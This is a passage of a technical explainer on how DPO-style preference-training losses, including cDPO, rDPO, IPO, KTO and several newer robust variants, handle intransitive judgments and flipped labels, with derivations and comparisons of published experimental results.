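The full version includes a KL penalty with strength τ, as RLHF does, and the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove that, when the policy can assign any probabilities, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T rounds is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)). The final policy itself converges, so there is no need to store and average earlier ones, which would take a lot of storage and computation with language models.

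They also argue that the equilibrium represents a divided population better. In their example, each of three groups has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent, and together these preferences form a nearly even cycle. If one group is slightly smaller than the others, a policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward always gives the same answer, and a slight shift in the population can change which answer that is. The equilibrium policy still gives each answer close to one third of the time.

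This contrast leaves out the KL penalty in RLHF. If the smaller group is 3 percentage points below a third, the largest fitted reward is only about 0.03 above the middle one. At β = 0.1, DPO would make that answer about 1.35 times as likely relative to the middle one, which is a modest change rather than a sudden switch. The criticism fits KTO better, because KTO keeps pushing weakly in the same direction however small the imbalance is.

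For language models, the method has to generate two answers for each prompt during training and run the preference model on them, which takes a lot of computation that DPO and KTO avoid. Munos and colleagues tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The version whose opponent stayed close to the current policy beat an RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons. A version that trained only against the fixed starting model lost to the same RLHF model 85.2% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that they didn't fully tune the methods and didn't intend the experiment to show that one approach is better. The experiment also doesn't show whether loops affected the result.

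### How often judges produce loops

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with at least three annotators who rank the answers at random, the chance of a loop approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. With three annotators, three answers and all rankings equally likely, the chance is 1 in 18. Real annotators agree on many answers, so these figures are weak evidence of how common loops are in practice.

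Most measurements of intransitivity concern language models acting as judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare answers to AlpacaEval instructions from sets of three language models. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because judges often favour an answer for its position. The table gives the percentage of instructions on which each judge's preferences violated transitivity.

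| The three models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly different in quality | 4.0 | 21.4 |
| One clearly best, the other two close | 6.0 | 22.5 |
| One clearly worst, the other two close | 4.0 | 22.9 |
| All three close | 8.5 | 20.9 |

A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would form a loop 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance. Xu and colleagues suspect that it couldn't distinguish the answers and relied on biases such as position. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most loops when all three models were about equally good. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other studies and reports the same broad pattern, with loops common overall and more frequent for weaker judges. Both judges in the table are old, so current models may do better.

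Noise can produce loops in individual verdicts even when the underlying preferences aren't cyclic. If three answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, one verdict per pair produces a loop about 13% of the time. Collecting more verdicts per pair would remove these loops, because the majority verdicts would converge on the correct order. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, they found no loops among the 20 models they compared.

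Repeating the comparisons helps to tell the two kinds of loop apart, but Pokharel and colleagues show that a judge's consistency within a run and its stability between runs can vary independently. In their tests on housing and emergency-room priorities, a Llama model was the most consistent within a run, while a Qwen model gave the most stable rankings. A loop that persists over many repetitions may still come from consistent orderings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model can switch between several such orderings, which form a loop only when its choices are combined, as the three annotators' choices do in the even loop.

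Comparable rates for people are hard to find. Munos and colleagues note that psychologists have debated since at least 1969 whether individuals have intransitive preferences. Measuring this in preference data would require people to judge all three pairs from a set of three answers, and many datasets aren't built that way. Some datasets can't contain a cycle within a prompt. SHP-2, a larger successor to SHP, infers preferences from the scores of online comments (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026, *LFQA-HP-1M*), and scores always put answers in a consistent order.

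UltraFeedback also has no loops among the answers to one prompt, because its labels come from GPT-4's scores for individual answers. Such loops therefore can't help explain why KTO outperformed DPO on UltraFeedback, although Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that noisy and intransitive feedback is part of the reason. Loops can appear when a judge compares the same answers in pairs instead, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) measures how often this happens.

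Inconsistent labels on similar prompts could still have a comparable effect, because a model generalises across prompts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset and the reward models trained on it, says that loops typically arise in clusters of such labels. It compares suspicious labels with a human-verified set, corrects or down-weights the ones that conflict, and then trains an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. This deals with loops caused by bad labels before training with either loss, but it doesn't help when a loop reflects what people really want.

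## Correcting DPO with label smoothing and debiasing

Developers who expect wrong labels can clean the dataset before training, or keep the labels and change the loss. Conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO) take the second approach. Both require the developer to assume a flip rate ε for the pairs, and both use the loss that a pair would have if its label were reversed. cDPO adds a share of this reversed loss and rDPO subtracts a share, so they change the policy in opposite ways.

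### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, described cDPO in a 2023 note on noisy preferences. It gives the recorded label a weight of 1 − ε and the reversed label a weight of ε:

(1 − ε)[−log σ(u)] + ε[−log σ(−u)].

Researchers who train classifiers call this label smoothing. With ε at 0.2, the model aims for 80% confidence in each recorded label instead of 100%. Because −log σ(−u) equals −log σ(u) + u, the loss simplifies to

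−log σ(u) + εu.

The label-smoothed loss is the DPO loss plus εu, where u is the scaled margin. The added term lowers each pair's gradient weight from σ(−u) to σ(−u) − ε. The weight reaches zero at u = log[(1 − ε)/ε], which is 1.39 for ε = 0.2. Above that value, the weight is negative and the update reduces the margin.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same loss from a model of the noise. If annotators flip labels at rate ε, the policy implies that a record ranks A above B with probability (1 − ε)σ(u) + εσ(−u). The negative logarithm of this probability is the natural loss for noisy labels, and the cDPO loss is an upper bound on it.

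Ordinary DPO also has an optimal margin of 1.39 when annotators flip 20% of the labels, but there the limit arises because the wrong records counteract the correct ones. Under cDPO, the loss on each record is lowest at a finite margin, even if all the labels are right. When the data does contain flips, cDPO therefore adds to the distortion they cause in DPO's average loss. With 20% flips and ε set to 0.2, the optimal margin is 0.75 for cDPO, compared with 1.39 for DPO. With 40% flips and ε set to 0.4, it is 0.08 for cDPO and 0.41 for DPO.

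cDPO can limit memorisation, because training on a single wrong record stops at a margin of 1.39 instead of continuing without end. This limit is loose when β is small. At β = 0.1, the odds of the wrong answer over the right one can still grow about a million-fold.

### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss whose average over random flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels. Their rDPO loss is

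{(1 − ε)[−log σ(u)] − ε[−log σ(−u)]} / (1 − 2ε),

and the same identity as before reduces it to

−log σ(u) − [ε / (1 − 2ε)]u.

rDPO adds a bonus for larger margins to the DPO loss, instead of the penalty that label smoothing adds. When ε is 0.2, the bonus lowers the loss by a third of the margin.

For the proof, let u now be the margin in favour of the truly better answer, so that a correct record has a margin of u and a flipped one has a margin of −u.

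1. The average DPO loss is (1 − ε)[−log σ(u)] + ε[−log σ(−u)] = −log σ(u) + εu.
2. The average recorded margin is (1 − ε)u − εu = (1 − 2ε)u, so the average bonus is εu.
3. Subtracting the bonus leaves −log σ(u), the DPO loss on the clean label.

Suppose 20 of 100 records of one pair are flipped, and the margin is 3 in favour of the right answer. rDPO gives each correct record a weight of 0.38 and each flipped one a weight of 1.29. The weights total 30.5 for the correct records, which increase the margin, and 25.7 for the flipped ones, which reduce it. The difference is 4.7, the same as the total weight of 100 clean records under DPO. With ordinary DPO weights, the flipped records would total 19.1 and the correct ones 3.8, so the margin would shrink.

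Chowdhury and colleagues also bound the reward that the trained policy loses compared with the best one. When the data cover all the relevant features, the loss of reward is at most of the order of

[√κ / (γβ(1 − 2ε))] · √(d/n).

Here n is the number of pairs and d the number of parameters. The number κ is large when the starting model's answers rarely show features that matter for other policies, and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins that the policy can reach. The bound implies that rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, the same factor as for KTO under random flips.

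The bound applies to log-linear policies, which compute an answer's probability from fixed features with one trainable weight each. A language model in which only the last layer is trained roughly fits this description. For neural networks in general, Chowdhury and colleagues concede that their estimate of the error in the parameters doesn't shrink to zero as the data grows. The bound can also be very loose. If scaled margins can reach 5, γ is below 0.007, which makes the bound more than 150 times as large as it would be at γ = 1.

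Correcting the average loss increases its variance. The two possible DPO losses differ by u, so the variance of the rDPO loss before the division by 1 − 2ε is ε(1 − ε)u². Chowdhury and colleagues point out that this variance stays bounded if the margins do. The division restores the average loss to its full size, but it also multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − 2ε)². The variance is then 0.44u² at 20% flips, 6u² at 40% and about 25u² at 45%, and it grows without limit as ε approaches one half. Leaving out the division doesn't help, because the average loss then shrinks towards zero while much of the random variation remains.

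The rDPO loss has a further problem when each pair appears only once. Its value on a single record has no lower limit, because the bonus keeps growing with the margin. The weight of a record never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), so a model that makes many passes through the data can keep lowering its loss by memorising every label, right or wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their theory by limiting the size of the parameters. In practice, developers would have to rely on short training or some other limit.

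### The pull of a contradicted pair

KTO gives little weight to an answer whose label the policy strongly contradicts. Neither correction to DPO does this. The table shows the weight of one recorded pair at an ε of 0.2, where a negative weight means that the update goes against the recorded label.

| Loss | u = −5 | u = 0 | u = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| cDPO | 0.79 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
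| rDPO | 1.33 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Exact noisy likelihood | 0.020 | 0.30 | 0.005 |

Both corrections shift the DPO weight curve by a constant, down by 0.2 for cDPO and up by 0.33 for rDPO. Pairs whose labels the model strongly contradicts therefore still get the largest weight under either loss. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO takes a larger step in the wrong direction than DPO on a pair with a flipped label. They rely on correct labels being more common, so that the average update is right.

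The bottom row is the loss that cDPO bounds, −log[(1 − ε)σ(u) + εσ(−u)]. Its weight nearly disappears at u = −5, much as KTO's does, because under its noise model such a record is probably flipped. With ε = 0.2, the chance that the label is correct is only 2.6%. With the same ε, the loss levels off at log 5 (about 1.61) instead of growing with the error.

Averaged over random flips, this loss differs in value from the clean DPO loss, which is why Chowdhury and colleagues set it aside, but its minimum is in the same place. If a share p of careful annotators would prefer A, random flips change the recorded share to (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). The average loss is lowest when the predicted share matches the recorded share, which happens when σ(u) = p, as with clean labels. So a pairwise loss can both correct the average and discount contradicted pairs. This loss isn't convex, however, and like KTO it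 can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that the model finds difficult.

### IPO's finite target

IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) is another pairwise loss with a finite optimum. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation of DPO, gives its inventors' reason for it, which is that DPO's logistic transformation can overfit. IPO uses a squared loss instead:

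(u − 1/2)².

IPO stops training on a pair at a scaled margin u of 0.5, or 5 nats at β = 0.1. This limits how far the policy can go in memorising a wrong label, and the limit is tighter than cDPO's at ε = 0.2. But the weight of a pair is 1 − 2u, so a wrong label's influence grows without limit as the policy moves against it. The weight is 1 at the start and 11 at u = −5, whereas DPO's weight can at most double from its starting value.

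Margins of −5 should be rare in an IPO run, since the loss pulls every margin towards 0.5, but the imbalance also appears at small margins. When the policy favours the right answer by 0.4, a correct record has a weight of 0.2 and a flipped one has a weight of 1.8. The flipped record has nine times the weight under IPO, but would have only 1.5 times the weight under DPO.

IPO does better on average. Its optimal margin is p − 1/2, and random flips at rate ε multiply that margin by 1 − 2ε. At 20% flips, for example, the optimal margin for a preference with p = 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Because the factor is the same for every pair, a developer who knows the flip rate can compensate by lowering β. Under DPO, flips shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones.

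Chowdhury and colleagues mention that their correction also works for IPO. With IPO's squared loss, the correction only moves the target from 0.5 to 0.5/(1 − 2ε), or 0.83 at a 20% flip rate, and adds no discount for contradicted pairs.

### The first experiments with rDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues tested these losses in 2024 on two tasks, using models that are now old. The first task was to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. They took the first 20 tokens of each review, had a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large model write four continuations, and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. After removing pairs with nearly equal rewards, they had 10,000 pairs for training and 2,000 for evaluation. They flipped pairs at random with 40% probability and trained for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes through the data.

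The table compares the classifier's average score for the resulting reviews with the optimal margin for a clear preference when 40% of labels are flipped. The margins are calculated from the loss formulas, assuming ε = 0.4 for cDPO. SLiC uses a hinge loss, which falls linearly to zero at a margin of 1.

| Method | Average reward | Optimal scaled margin |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| cDPO | 0.83 | 0.08 |
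| DPO | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| SLiC | 0.90 | 1 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | no limit |
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 | no limit |

The scores rise almost exactly in line with the margins. This fits the theory of rDPO, but the choice of β may be a simpler explanation for part of rDPO's lead. If all the methods used the same β, cDPO and IPO had target gaps of about a tenth of a unit, and a lower β might have improved their scores. A comparison with β tuned separately for each loss would show how much of the advantage comes from debiasing.

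DPO's scores averaged 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.32, which is what we would expect if about one review in eight was clearly negative and the rest clearly positive. The standard deviations measure the spread between reviews, not between training runs, so they can't show how reliably rDPO would win if someone repeated the experiment. DPO's average also changed a lot during training, from 0.93 after 200 steps to 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 600, while rDPO's stayed at 0.99.

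In the same task, Chowdhury and colleagues applied the corrections to the reward model in RLHF and then trained the policy with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Ordinary PPO scored 0.78, the smoothed version 0.87 and the debiased version 0.94. Smoothing helped here, although it hurt DPO. PPO trains the policy on the reward model's scores for new answers, so smoothing may have helped by making those scores less extreme.

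For the second task, they used Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations without adding any label flips. They tried four values of ε for rDPO, from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. They then trained cDPO with the same value. They measured how much each method improved on the starting model's win rate against the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Method | GPT-2 Large | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters |
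|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.20% | 45.78% |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 18.34% | 39.16% |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 24.32% | 51.20% |

A Llama 2 chat model judged the first column and GPT-4 the second. The methods rank in the same order as on IMDb, but the comparison is biased towards rDPO because Chowdhury and colleagues chose ε based on rDPO's results. The experiment can't show that rDPO corrected real errors, since nobody knows which labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. The bonus makes every update stronger, and that alone could have raised the scores.

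### Choosing the flip rate

The flip rate is sometimes known exactly. To protect annotators' privacy, software can reverse each choice with a fixed probability before storing it, so no record reveals for certain what a person chose. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) defines privacy using a parameter that sets how much one record may reveal. A value of 1 requires a flip rate of about 27%.

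Zhou and colleagues combine this privacy noise with an adversary who inspects the dataset and can change a limited share of the labels. They find that corruption does more damage after the privacy step than before it. The rDPO formula gives some intuition for this. Random flips weaken the effect of earlier corruption along with the rest of the preference signal, and debiasing then restores both to full strength. Corruption added after the flips isn't weakened, but debiasing still amplifies it by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), or about 2.2 at a 27% flip rate. Their proofs assume linear models, but they report the same pattern in experiments with GPT-2 Large.

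They also improve on the guarantee for rDPO. In their analysis, the gap between the trained policy and the best one shrinks as 1/√n, while they attribute a rate of n^(−1/4) to Chowdhury and colleagues. Halving the gap would then take four times as much data instead of sixteen. Chowdhury and colleagues' general bound includes a term that causes the slower rate, and they drop that term when the data cover all the features.

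Usually the developer has to guess. Suppose annotators flip labels at a rate of ε but the developer sets rDPO to ε′. At the optimum for a pair with a true preference share of p, the policy's predicted share satisfies

σ(u) − 1/2 = (p − 1/2) · (1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2ε′).

As long as the true and guessed noise rates are both below 50%, the policy still ranks the two answers correctly. A guess that is too low corrects only part of the shrinkage in the margin. With a true rate of 20% and a guess of 10%, the margin for a pair whose true preference is certain is log 7, or 1.95, compared with 1.39 under DPO.

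Guessing too high a rate is riskier. If the true rate is 10% and the guess is 20%, a pair with a reward gap of 1 gets a margin of 1.44. For a gap of 3, the formula gives a predicted share above 100%, so the margin grows for as long as training continues. Errors in cDPO's ε do less harm because its optimal margins stay finite.

It is easy to guess too high a noise rate, because estimates such as the 20 to 40% that Liang and colleagues cite often include honest disagreement. Suppose 27% of careful annotators prefer the worse of two answers, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a reward gap of 1, and a developer therefore sets ε′ to 0.27. Then rDPO counts all the minority's labels as errors and pushes the model towards the majority's answer without limit.

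Chowdhury and colleagues recommend choosing ε by cross-validation, training with several values and comparing the results on held-out pairs. This can work even if the held-out labels contain random flips, because a model that ranks a fraction *a* of the pairs correctly will match a fraction (1 − ε)*a* + ε(1 − *a*) of the noisy labels, which increases with *a*. But the best ε may differ from the true flip rate, since ε also changes the strength of the updates.

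No single value of ε is right if the flip rate varies between pairs. Suppose annotators flip 2% of easy pairs and 38% of difficult ones, and the developer correctly estimates the average at 20%. rDPO then multiplies each preference probability's distance from 50% by 1.6 on easy pairs and by 0.4 on difficult ones. For a reward gap of 1, the optimal margin is 1.9 on an easy pair and 0.37 on a difficult one. If annotators get a type of pair wrong more than half the time, rDPO learns the wrong order for it whatever ε the developer chooses.

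Some later methods therefore estimate how reliable each label is. *RE-PO* (2026) infers the probability that each label is correct using expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating these probabilities and refitting the model. If the estimates depend on the policy in the same way as in the exact likelihood loss, they will discount contradicted pairs, whether they are mislabelled or only difficult. *DPO-PRO* (2025) instead treats the preference probabilities as uncertain and optimises for unfavourable values. This amounts to DPO with a penalty for overconfidence where the preference is weak, so it resembles cDPO more than rDPO.

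TRL, Hugging Face's training library, includes rDPO under the setting `loss_type="robust"`. The parameter `label_smoothing` sets ε, which must be at least 0 and below 0.5, and the documentation gives 0.1 as a typical value. According to an older version of the *TRL documentation*, the same parameter turned the default loss into cDPO. The current page describes it only for rDPO and another method, EXO, so anyone who wants cDPO should check the code of the installed version. The default loss, named `"sigmoid"`, is DPO's −log σ(u), not the symmetric sigmoid loss. Choosing `"ipo"` gives the squared loss.

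### Smoothing and debiasing single answers

Corrections for flipped binary labels are older than DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues take their model of random flips partly from a 2013 paper on binary classifiers by Natarajan and others. They extend their own correction to reward models, hinge and squared losses, and rankings of several answers, but they don't discuss losses on single answers such as KTO's.

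For KTO with equal weights, neither correction would change much. Its loss is symmetric, so smoothing, like random flips on average, multiplies every update by 1 − 2ε. Debiasing turns a loss of L into (L − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which divides every update by the same factor. Changing the learning rate would have the same effect as either correction, and an optimiser such as AdamW cancels most of the rescaling. Both corrections leave the discount on contradicted answers unchanged.

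Smoothing can do harm when the weights are unequal. In the earlier example, λ_D was 10, λ_U was 1, and 5% flips reduced the average push against a bad answer from 1 to 0.45. Smoothing with an ε of 0.05 changes the weights the same way the flips do. Together they reduce the push to −0.045, so KTO would slightly raise the probability of bad answers.

Debiasing fixes the problem without a new loss. An answer has the same weight on the KTO curve under either label, so the correction only changes the two λ values. In the example, λ_D becomes 10.6 and λ_U becomes 1.6, and with 5% of labels flipped, the average pushes are again 10 and 1. The ratio of the new weights is 6.6, the same as in the earlier calculation that gave the two recorded classes equal total weight.

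The same approach also works when the flip rates are unequal. If annotators mislabel 10% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, setting λ_D to 1.29 and λ_U to 1.57 makes the average push equal to 1 for both kinds of answer. As with rDPO, this corrects only the average, and the developer has to know the flip rates.

The corrections would affect BCO, which trains on single answers with a logistic loss, much as they affect DPO. With δ fixed and ε = 0.2, smoothing would stop training on a good answer at βr − δ = 1.39, and debiasing would add a bonus that grows with βr − δ. So whether smoothing does more than rescale depends on the shape of the loss, not on whether the data come in pairs.

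## What experiments with flipped pairs have measured

Researchers test how wrong labels affect a loss by adding some on purpose. They swap the better and worse answers in a random share of the training pairs, train a model with each loss on the same altered data, and judge the models' answers. Because they know which pairs they swapped, they can also check whether a method finds them. Chowdhury and colleagues' 2024 test on film reviews worked this way, and later studies have mostly repeated it with newer models and more losses.

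The added flips come on top of errors already in the dataset, so a result at "0% flips" is rarely a result on clean labels. If 10% of the labels were already wrong, flipping a random 30% of all pairs raises the share of wrong labels to 34% rather than 40%, because some of the flips correct existing errors.

Win rates also depend on the opponent. Some studies compare each model with a DPO model trained on unflipped labels, and others with a DPO model trained on the same flipped data. Against the second kind of opponent, a method can appear to improve as noise increases. Cho and colleagues report that ROPO's win rate on Nectar-60k, a sample of 60,000 comparisons, was 25.9% without added flips, 56.5% at a flip rate of 20% and 69.3% at 30%. The win rate probably rose because the flips damaged the DPO opponent more than they damaged ROPO.

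### Losses that judge each pair separately

cDPO and rDPO shift the weight of every pair by the same amount. Several other losses use the scaled margin u to decide how far to trust each pair, much as KTO uses r − z0 for single answers.

Dr.DPO, or distributionally robust DPO, changes how the losses in a batch combine. It minimises

−β′ log[average of σ(u)^(1/β′)],

where β′ is a second constant. Differentiating this gives each pair its DPO weight, σ(−u), multiplied by σ(u)^(1/β′) and divided by the batch average of σ(u)^(1/β′). A pair that the policy contradicts has a small σ(u), so it loses weight. As β′ grows, the loss approaches ordinary DPO.

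At the common setting β′ = 1, the weight is proportional to σ(u)σ(−u), which is KTO's curve. Dr.DPO's loss is the negative logarithm of the average σ(u), so minimizing it also minimizes the average sigmoid loss, 1 − σ(u). Apart from a rescaling of each batch, Dr.DPO at this setting is the sigmoid version of SymPO.

Fujisawa and colleagues nevertheless list Dr.DPO among the losses on which an extreme flipped pair keeps some influence. In their general theorem, they evaluate each loss on the flipped pairs alone. If a batch contained only flipped pairs, dividing by the batch average would cancel the reduction in their weight. But in a batch of mostly correct pairs, the formula gives a strongly contradicted pair a weight close to zero, so they seem to judge Dr.DPO too harshly.

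Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, replaces the KL divergence behind DPO with a divergence that is less sensitive to outliers. This multiplies the influence of a flipped pair by σ(u)^γ, where γ is 2 by default. The influence therefore falls to zero as the policy's disagreement with the label grows, which is the redescending property. For training they use an approximation, which they call coarse. At γ = 2 the loss for one pair is

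−3σ(u)² + 2σ(u)³.

At its default setting, Hölder-DPO's loss has slope −6[σ(u)σ(−u)]², so it weights each pair in proportion to the square of KTO's curve, σ(u)σ(−u). The losses for a label and its opposite always add up to −1, so the loss is symmetric, like that of KTO with equal weights.

The table shows how each weight changes from its starting value as the margin moves. It leaves out Dr.DPO's batch average, which all pairs in a batch share.

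| Loss | u = −5 | u = −3 | u = −1 | u = 0 | u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.46 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Dr.DPO at β′ = 1 (KTO's curve) | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Hölder-DPO at γ = 2 | 0.0007 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.03 |

ROPO combines the logistic and sigmoid losses, so outliers still have some influence on training. Only the sigmoid part, the noise-aware term, gives less weight to pairs whose labels conflict with the model's ranking. To reduce the influence of outliers, ROPO repeatedly removes pairs that look mislabeled, up to a set limit. This can remove a flipped pair, but it doesn't reverse the label so that the model can learn the correct preference from it.

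PLC-DPO tries to do that. For each pair, Cho and colleagues subtract a running average of recent margins from u and divide by their running standard deviation. The result, z, feeds three scores:

- clean: log prior + z/0.55
- flipped: log prior − z/0.55
- tied: log prior − |z|/1.15

The priors are fixed starting preferences, and the two divisors are the default settings. A softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The loss combines the ordinary DPO loss, the reversed DPO loss and a loss that discourages large margins in either direction, each weighted by its share. If the three priors were equal, a pair one standard deviation below the average would get a flipped share of 91%. The first 7% of the training run uses plain DPO, and confident estimates count for more than uncertain ones.

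*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) introduced RW-DPO, which gives each pair a reliability between 0 and 1. Pairs that the policy agrees with, or contradicts only mildly, keep a reliability of exactly 1. Lower values weaken the update, 0.5 removes it and 0 reverses it. If every pair had a reliability of 1 − ε, the loss would be the exact noisy likelihood, which cDPO bounds from above.

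The other method is CompassDPO (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). After the first 30% of training, it mixes the reversed loss into the few pairs in each batch with the most negative margins. It also caps part of the excess loss on the 30% of pairs that the policy fits worst.

KTO corrects less than these last three methods because it can reduce an answer's weight but never reverse its label. It also measures disagreement on a fixed scale, so when β is small it reduces an answer's weight only after a very large gap has opened. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO divide each margin by the spread of the others, so β cancels out and they start correcting while all the margins are still tiny. However, some pairs always lie far below the rest, even in a dataset without errors, so these two methods can treat correct labels as errors. PLC-DPO also subtracts the average margin, so it can treat a pair as flipped even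 when the policy mildly agrees with the label.

### Results at different flip rates

The three experiments in the table used the same flip rates. Liu and colleagues trained Pythia, an older open model with 2.8 billion parameters, for one epoch on about 26,900 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the model's answers were safer than the dataset's preferred answers. Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters for two epochs on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. A reward model compared the Qwen model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO for two epochs on unflipped labels. Cho and colleagues trained the same Qwen model for one epoch on a larger UltraFeedback set. They used the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark to compare it with a model trained with DPO for one epoch on unflipped labels.

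All figures are win rates in percent, and they are comparable only within one experiment.

| Tested by | Loss | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | DPO | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 |
| | IPO | 45.3 | 43.6 | 43.4 | 42.2 |
| | cDPO | 45.3 | 44.4 | 43.9 | 42.7 |
| | rDPO | 46.5 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 43.0 |
| | Dr.DPO | 57.4 | 56.6 | 54.8 | 52.9 |
| | CompassDPO | 59.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 55.1 |
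| Luo and colleagues | DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| | cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| | rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| | PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| | RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |
| Cho and colleagues | rDPO | 54.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |
| | γ-PO | 52.5 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 31.3 |
| | Dr.DPO | 53.1 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
| | RE-PO | 61.3 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| | ROPO | 58.8 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
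| | PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

γ-PO sets a separate target margin for each pair and adjusts it during training. The table has no row for KTO, because none of the three groups reports KTO results on flipped pairs.

In each experiment, the researchers' own method came first or tied for first. The best independent evidence is for PLC-DPO. Luo and colleagues, who had no reason to favour it, ran it with its released code and settings, and it did as well as their own method.

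Liu and colleagues' experiment mainly shows that CompassDPO and Dr.DPO are better than DPO on this task, with or without added flips. CompassDPO scored 15.7 points higher than DPO before any flips and 13.3 points higher at 30%. DPO's score fell by only 2.4 points over that range, compared with 4.8 for CompassDPO, but DPO had gained little over the untrained model's score of 40.2. At 30% flips, DPO kept about 40% of its gain, while CompassDPO and Dr.DPO kept about three quarters of theirs, so the two methods are more robust by this measure.

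A second measure from the same experiment fits this reading. A safety classifier classified 73% of the untrained model's answers to the dataset's prompts as unsafe. DPO lowered this to 57% with the original labels, but only to 69% with 30% of the labels flipped. CompassDPO lowered it to 13% and 22%, respectively.

Cho and colleagues' figures are the least precise. With 80 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 5.6 points, and each figure comes from a single training run. When they trained DPO with three random seeds on unflipped data and compared the results with one of those runs, the average win rate was 41.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. Without noise from seeds and prompts, the average would have been close to 50%. Noise of this size is enough to explain why ROPO and PLC-DPO appear to do best at 20% flips. The large gap at 30% between these two methods and the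 others is harder to explain by chance.

The rDPO row in that experiment may show results for a different method with a similar name, because Cho and colleagues credit rDPO in their list of baselines to a paper on separating length from quality.

In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ROPO and PLC-DPO were also close on two other preference datasets when 30% of the pairs were flipped. On Nectar-60k, ROPO won 69.3% of comparisons with DPO trained on the same data, and PLC-DPO won 72.3%. On ORPO-mix-40k, they won 68.7% and 69.5%. Without added flips, however, ROPO scored 25.9% on Nectar-60k and PLC-DPO scored 50.0%, so filtering can evidently hurt performance when the labels are good.

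Fujisawa and colleagues tested Hölder-DPO at flip rates of up to 40%, training for three epochs. On OASST1, a set of multilingual conversations, GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the dataset's preferred ones. These are the win rates at 40% flips:

| Loss | Ministral, 8 billion parameters | NeMo, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0 | 60.2 |
| rDPO | 57.4 | 59.9 |
| Dr.DPO | 60.6 | 62.0 |
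| Hölder-DPO | 63.1 | 64.7 |

They also repeated the film-review task with GPT-2 Large. At 40% flips, Hölder-DPO earned an average reward of 0.94 and beat every other loss, including rDPO, which had scored 0.99 at the same flip rate in Chowdhury and colleagues' own experiment on this task. The two groups prepared the models and data somewhat differently, but the results show that a method's score can depend heavily on who runs the test.

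Dr.DPO's results vary too. It beat DPO by 11 to 13 points in Liu and colleagues' experiment and by about 2 points on OASST1, but it was among the methods whose performance fell steeply in Cho and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that β was 0.1 in the first two experiments and 0.01 in the third. A small β makes the scaled margins small, so Dr.DPO gives all pairs nearly the same weight, as DPO does.

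### How the damage depends on training length

Luo and colleagues trained models with each loss for either one or two epochs, using three seeds in each setting. They compared every model with a DPO model trained for two epochs on unflipped labels. The table shows each method's lead, in percentage points, over DPO trained for the same number of epochs on the same flipped data.

| Loss | Epochs | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
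|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 1 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| cDPO | 2 | −2.0 | −5.1 | −4.6 |
| rDPO | 1 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| rDPO | 2 | +3.5 | +4.9 | +5.5 |

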